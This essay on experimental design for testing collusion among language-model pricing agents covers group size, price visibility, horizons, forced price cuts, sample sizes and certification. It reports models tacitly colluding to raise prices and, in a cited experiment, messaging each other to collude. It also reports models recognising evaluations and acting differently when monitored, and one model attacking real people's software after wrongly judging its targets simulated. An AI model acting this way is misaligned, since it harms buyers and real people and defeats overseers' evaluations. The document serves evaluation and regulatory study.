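One experiment can vary four factors: the number of agents (two, three, four or five), whether rivals' prices are visible, whether the ending is random or known, and whether agents can exchange messages. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Each model is tested in all 32, and all the firms in a market use the same model. Combining the factors takes fewer runs than four separate experiments because every run provides evidence on all of them. It can also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, for example whether messages make group size matter less.

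Every prompt includes the number of sellers, the unit cost, a price ceiling and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The history lists the last 20 periods one by one, with the agent's own prices, sales and profits. In half of the cells it also lists each rival's price. The layout should otherwise stay the same, because in experiments by Bichler and colleagues, summarising the history lowered prices about as much as hiding rivals' prices did.

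Before it sets a price, each agent writes a message of up to 40 words. The program delivers the message to all rivals in the cells with messages and deletes it in the silent ones. If silent agents wrote nothing, only the others would get an extra chance to reason, which could change prices regardless of the messages' content. When Fish and colleagues tested the value of GPT-4's notes, they likewise required every agent to write notes, even those whose notes the program erased, so that all agents had equal "space to think".

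The program should run the experimental conditions in random order because providers can change a model without notice. Lee collected his runs on two consecutive days and could not rule out such a change. If all the two-agent runs took place on Monday and all the five-agent runs on Friday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of group size.

### Changing the number of agents but not the incentive

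In the logit market, the temptation to undercut grows with the number of firms, which could reduce collusion by itself. Hanaki and Masiliūnas solved this problem for quantity competition by making each firm's price depend on its rivals' average output. Their market extends to five firms if $\theta$ is 3/4.

The same idea works for prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* uses a linear demand function in its two-firm theory. If the average of all rivals' prices takes the place of the single rival's price, firm $i$ sells

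$$q_i = a - b\,p_i + \frac{d}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} p_j,$$

or nothing if this is negative. The Nash and joint-monopoly prices are then

$$p^N=\frac{a+bc}{2b-d}, \qquad p^M=\frac{a+(b-d)c}{2(b-d)},$$

and neither depends on $n$. With $a=0.96$, $b=1$, $d=2/3$ and a unit cost of 1, the Nash price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price 1.94, which is close to the two-firm logit market. Each firm earns 0.221 at the Nash price and 0.295 at the monopoly price. The best way to undercut the monopoly price is to charge 1.63, which earns 0.393 for one period, whatever the number of rivals.

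| Firms | Discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price | Sales each rival loses to the best price cut | Belief needed about each rival, $\delta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 67% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 33% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 22% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 17% | 0.56 |

The last column shows how much a firm must trust each of its independent rivals for collusion to be worth trying. The required trust rises steeply even though the temptation to undercut is constant. If the index still fell as agents joined this market, the likely causes would be the greater need for trust and the weaker effect of one firm's price on each of the others. The weaker effect also makes price cuts harder to notice when prices are hidden, so hiding prices may matter more in larger groups.

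The evaluation could add four cells that repeat the logit market with visible prices, no messages and a random ending. If the number effect is larger there than in the linear market, the difference shows how much the changing incentives contribute. This comparison is informative only if pairs collude without messages in the linear market, but hardly anybody colluded in the normalized markets of Hanaki and Masiliūnas.

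### The stated horizon and the real one

A prompt can state one horizon while the program imposes another. For example, agents may be told to ignore the future but play for hundreds of periods. If the prompt stated a continuation probability of 0.95 and the program applied it from the start, most games would end too early to study, since only about one in 27,000 would reach period 200.

A compromise is to guarantee 150 periods and then continue with probability 0.95 after each one, which adds 19 periods on average. Because 0.95 is well above 0.57, patient firms could sustain the monopoly price throughout. For each run with a random ending, the program draws the length in advance and gives a second run the same length, so the two runs differ in what the agents know but not in how long they play. The prompt in the first run gives the continuation rule, and the prompt in the second gives the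 last period.

Every run includes periods 101 to 150, so the main index can be calculated from them. The effect of a known end needs a separate measure, such as the average price in the last ten periods minus the average in periods 101 to 150. If this difference is clearly more negative with a known end than without one, agents are responding to the end as people do.

Language models also allow a test that is impossible with people. The program can stop a run at period 120, copy it several times, and change one sentence in each copy. Agents in one copy are told that this is the last period, in another that ten periods remain, and in a third that the game continues with probability 0.95. All the copies have the same history and notes, so any systematic difference in the next price comes from that sentence. The test measures how agents respond to a stated horizon, but not what they would have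 learned by playing under it from the start.

Testing the effect of the chance of another period requires a separate experiment with many short games, at continuation probabilities of, say, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. An agent that follows the incentives should change its prices most between 0.5 and 0.8, because the threshold lies between them. An agent that treats a higher probability as a cue to charge more would probably change its prices more evenly. People respond more strongly to the continuation probability after a dozen games, so some agents should keep their notes from one game to the next and others should start afresh.

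### Competence, baselines and wording

We can't learn much about collusion from an agent that prices poorly as a monopolist. In the test that Fish and colleagues used to choose GPT-4, prices had to stay within 5 percent of the monopoly price in at least the middle 80 percent of periods 201 to 300. GPT-4 captured 99 percent of the possible profit in 96 percent of periods after the first 100. Closely related models can perform differently. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, DeepSeek-V3 failed the monopoly test but DeepSeek-V3.1 was usable.

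An agent that passes this test might still miss a profitable price cut in a market with rivals. A second test could place it among scripted firms that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the agent does. In the linear market, a capable agent should discover that cutting its price from 1.94 to 1.63 raises its profit by a third. If it stays at 1.94 for 150 periods, its high price among real rivals is not evidence that it fears retaliation, because it may have stopped looking for better prices.

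The evaluation also needs a baseline without repeated interaction. One version is a single-period game in which the prompt gives the demand formula. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* ran 50 such trials with a unit cost of 3 and other unfamiliar parameters, so the model could not rely on remembered answers. Another version draws new rivals from a large pool every period, which lets agents learn about demand but gives them little reason to expect retaliation from any particular rival. Subtracting the baseline price index from the index in the main experiment gives a better measure of what repetition adds than the main index alone. Telling agents to ignore the future is a poor substitute, since GPT-5-mini responded by pricing almost at cost.

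An evaluation should scale money amounts by a random factor in each run and recalculate every benchmark for that run's market. The factors of 1, 3.2 and 10 that Fish and colleagues used would still leave some round numbers, since the monopoly price with three logit firms would be 2.00, 6.40 or 20.00. Factors such as 1.37 or 4.3 would avoid this. The ratio of the price ceiling to the monopoly price should also vary, in case an agent opens at the midpoint of the allowed range. Fish and colleagues drew this ratio at random and got 2.34. Drawing a new ratio for every run would show whether opening prices follow the ceiling.

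Prompt wording needs the same treatment, because a single added instruction reversed the effect of hidden prices with GPT-5-mini. Researchers could write eight or more versions of the prompt and use each one equally often in every cell. More runs can't make up for too few wordings. If the effect of a factor varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 0.1 with four wordings. Eight wordings lower that minimum to 0.07, which is about the standard error needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

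### Forcing a price cut

High prices might respond to group size, observability and horizon as expected even if the threat of punishment isn't what sustains them, so some runs should include a forced price cut. As in Tran and Yu's experiment, the program copies a running market and forces one agent to cut its price in the copy. For this test, the program should make the copy after the market has settled at a high price, then run both versions for 30 more periods to show whether prices recover. The original is needed for comparison because the models' outputs are partly random, so prices may move even without a forced cut.

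Suppose the linear market has settled at a price of 1.94 and the program sets one agent's price to 1.63. That agent gains 0.098 in that period. Each later period in which all firms charge the Nash price lowers its profit by 0.074. At a discount factor of 0.95, one such period of punishment doesn't outweigh the gain, but two do. This holds for any number of firms, so groups of different sizes are easy to compare.

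If rivals leave their prices unchanged, punishment was not a real threat in that market, although the agents may have feared it anyway. If rivals cut their prices for long enough to make the forced cut unprofitable and then return to 1.94, their behaviour fits the narrow definition of collusion. A lasting fall in prices is harder to interpret because it could be a permanent punishment or a return to ordinary competition.

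Forcing one agent's price down by one cent, ten cents and 31 cents would show whether agents ignore all undercutting or only cuts too small to matter. The response is best measured in rivals' prices, because the agent whose price was cut will see a price in its records that it never chose, which could affect its next price. In the cells with hidden prices, the same test shows whether rivals can recognise a cut from their own sales. Fish and colleagues' implantation test complements this one by changing an agent's plan instead of its price.

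### How many runs

The number of runs depends mainly on how much outcomes vary from one run to the next. For a comparison of two cells with standard deviation $\sigma$, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $D$ at the 5 percent level requires about

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{D^2}$$

runs in each cell. Lee does not list standard deviations for his cells, but his 95 percent intervals, each based on 20 runs, imply them. Such an interval is about $2\times1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{20}$ wide. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it runs from 0.70 to 0.88, so $\sigma$ is about $0.18\times\sqrt{20}/3.92 = 0.21$.

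| Four firms running | Standard deviation of the collusion index | Runs per cell to detect a difference of 0.2 | Smallest difference that ten runs per cell can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 56 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 196 | 0.89 |

Adding a third firm made a difference of roughly 0.2 among Horstmann's students. With ten runs per cell, the chance of detecting a difference that size would be only a little better than even for Claude, the steadiest of these models, and below 25 percent for the others. Samples this small can differ widely even under identical settings. In Lee's data, four DeepSeek firms had an average index of 0.04 in the first ten runs and 0.43 in the next ten.

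More periods do not make up for too few runs. Agents see their past prices and their own notes, so each period depends on earlier ones, and once a market settles, later periods mostly repeat them. If prices never moved, treating the last 50 periods as 50 independent observations would make the standard error about seven times too small. By Lee's figures, averaging over 150 periods instead of 50 would reduce the variance between runs by only about 8 percent for DeepSeek and about 2 percent for Claude.

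The factorial design needs far fewer runs per cell because it averages over the other factors. For example, researchers can compare the 16 cells with visible prices to the 16 with hidden prices. The table gives the runs per cell needed to detect an effect of 0.2. In the last two rows, the effect is a difference between two differences.

| Comparison | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
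| Visible or hidden prices | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Two agents or four | 3 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| Whether messages change the effect of hiding prices | 5 | 14 | 23 | 50 |
| Whether messages change the gap between two and four agents | 9 | 28 | 46 | 99 |

Twenty-five runs per cell would cover the first two rows for all four models and the third for every model except GPT-5 nano. Each model would then need 800 runs and about 950,000 calls, including those for messages. That is more than five times as many calls as Lee made in total. At Claude Haiku 4.5's list price and the answer length Lee recorded, the output from one model's calls would cost about \$530. Prompts would add to this, and a large reasoning model would cost far more.

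These numbers assume that outcomes vary as much in every cell as in Lee's four-firm markets, and a pilot would have to check this. Prices varied much less for the small DeepSeek model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where the standard deviation of the average price in pairs was 0.027, or 0.06 on the price index, so ten runs were plenty for that comparison. Researchers should also name their main comparisons in advance, because thirty-two cells allow 496 pairwise comparisons, and about 25 would look significant at the 5 percent level even if no factor had any effect.

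### When to stop a run

Some convergence rules test whether firms' prices are close together, while others test whether prices have stopped changing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* requires firms' prices to stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods. Two agents that lowered their prices together from 2.00 to 1.50 would pass, although their market had not settled. Lee counts a run as converged if at most five of the last 50 periods contain a price change of more than half a cent by any firm. Four agents with steady but very different prices would pass his test.

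Lee's rule suits his experiment, where every market had four firms, but larger groups would fail it more often by chance. If each firm independently changed its price in 4 percent of periods, a two-firm market would pass about 80 percent of the time and a five-firm market about 8 percent. Using the average number of changes per firm removes this bias.

It is safer to run every game to its planned end and report whether it converged. In Lee's 300-period pilot, outcomes in periods 151 to 200 were almost the same as in periods 251 to 300, which supports using a fixed length. If the budget forces researchers to stop some runs early, they can let a random sample of those runs continue to see what early stopping misses.

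### Outcomes with several modes

A difference in means is hard to interpret when few runs are near the mean. Suppose half of the runs in a cell have an index of 0 and half have an index of 0.8. If a third agent lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.24, it may have reduced the index of every collusive run from 0.8 to 0.48, or it may have stopped a fifth of all runs from colluding. The average harm to buyers is about the same in both cases, but the explanation for the drop is different.

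Lee usefully separates runs with prices below cost, prices near the Nash level, partial collusion (an index between 0.15 and 0.6), near-monopoly prices and overpricing. His cut-off for overpriced runs, 0.30 above the monopoly price, needs adjusting when the number of firms varies, because in the logit market it corresponds to a price index of 1.66 with two firms but 1.38 with five. A fixed cut-off on the price index, such as 1.4, would treat all group sizes alike.

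Counting collusive runs discards information, so it often takes a larger sample than comparing average indices. Detecting a fall in the share of collusive runs from 85 to 65 percent takes about 73 runs per cell, while comparing average indices for Claude takes 17. Testing the mean and showing the whole distribution beside it is therefore better. Lee uses permutation tests, which reshuffle the labels of the runs thousands of times to measure how often chance produces a difference as large as the one observed. These tests don't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but they still need enough runs when outcomes are this spread out.

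### Models that recognise a test

A prompt that describes four firms, a unit cost of 1.00 and an unknown number of rounds looks like an economics experiment. If a model recognises it as one, the results could be biased in either direction. The model might compete because it infers that it is being tested on whether it follows competition law, or charge high prices because no real customer will pay them.

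The problem also arises outside markets. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model attacked real people's software during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

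In a pricing test, an agent's belief that it was playing a game does not excuse a collusive result. A competitive result also deserves suspicion, since DeepSeek-V3.1 agents lowered their prices when a prompt warned them about monitoring. Evaluators can compare a bare prompt, a prompt that resembles a seller's daily work, with product names, an inventory and irregular sales, and a prompt stating that the market is simulated. If prices are the same in all three versions, test recognition probably matters little. Counting how often the agents' notes mention a test is a weaker check, because an agent may not write down what it suspects.

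### From the laboratory to deployed systems

Real sellers rarely face markets this simple. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their environment has a single time horizon and leaves out many real-world complexities. Real demand changes, firms enter and leave, and one seller may set thousands of prices. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial systems where an agent proposes price changes and a human operator approves them. An operator might reject a sudden increase, or a cut that could start a price war, so the effect of human approval on collusion is hard to predict.

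Deployed agents may be able to communicate in ways that a laboratory test prevents. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could contact each other and did so to collude. A test in which agents cannot communicate may therefore understate how much the same agents would collude if they had email accounts.

Comparisons between conditions are more likely than the index itself to carry over to real markets. A regulator cannot use an index of 0.8 in a logit market to predict the price of petrol or hotel rooms, but an effect that appears across models, prompts and demand functions is worth looking for in sales data. Field research on older pricing software provides an example. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly adopted the software, but not when only one did. *On the Fragility of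 AI Agent Collusion* notes that language model pricing is too recent for public data on a similar scale, and calls for field studies as they become possible.

### Certification before deployment

If these tests were reliable, regulators could require them before a firm lets software set its prices. In 2018, Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. He suggested that authorities could test for this by feeding an algorithm different price histories. The forced price cut is one such test. Officials already expect firms to know what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme "if no one understands how its pricing technology actually works".

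The first difficulty is deciding what a certificate would cover. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditing a pricing agent requires examining more than its prompt and underlying model, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a firm deploys it. A certificate would have to specify the history format, the notes, how often the agent sets a price and what it sees of its rivals, and a firm could invalidate it by changing one of these settings.

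The evaluation would also have to test each model against different rivals. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek firms colluded much more with Gemini rivals than with one another. With ten approved models, a four-firm market could have 715 different combinations. Testing each model only against copies of itself would cover only ten of them.

Any pass mark would produce errors. If a regulator had required an index below 0.2 and allowed ten runs, four DeepSeek firms would have passed on Lee's first ten runs and failed on the next ten. More runs would reduce such errors, but providers replace their models every few months, and each replacement would need a new test. A model that recognises the test could pass and then behave differently in use.

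Certification also faces the legal objection that it would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully keep prices high by anticipating how rivals will react. Supporters can reply that software is easier to copy and test. But a ban that required proof of punishment would miss markets like Lee's, where prices stayed high although agents seldom responded to a price cut. A ban on high prices in the test would catch those markets, but also agents that merely price badly. Customers might welcome that, but it would regulate prices more than it would prohibit collusion.

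Auditing software after its release avoids some of these problems. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* mentions a proposal by Hartline and colleagues to audit pricing algorithms using the data they collect in operation. The audit checks whether a seller could have earned more by systematically charging other prices. An authority could also require firms to keep their agents' prompts, histories and model versions, so that it could restart a real market from a stored period and force a price cut. This would test the system that customers faced, but it would still require a realistic model of demand to work out what would happen after the cut, and access to model versions that the provider may have withdrawn.
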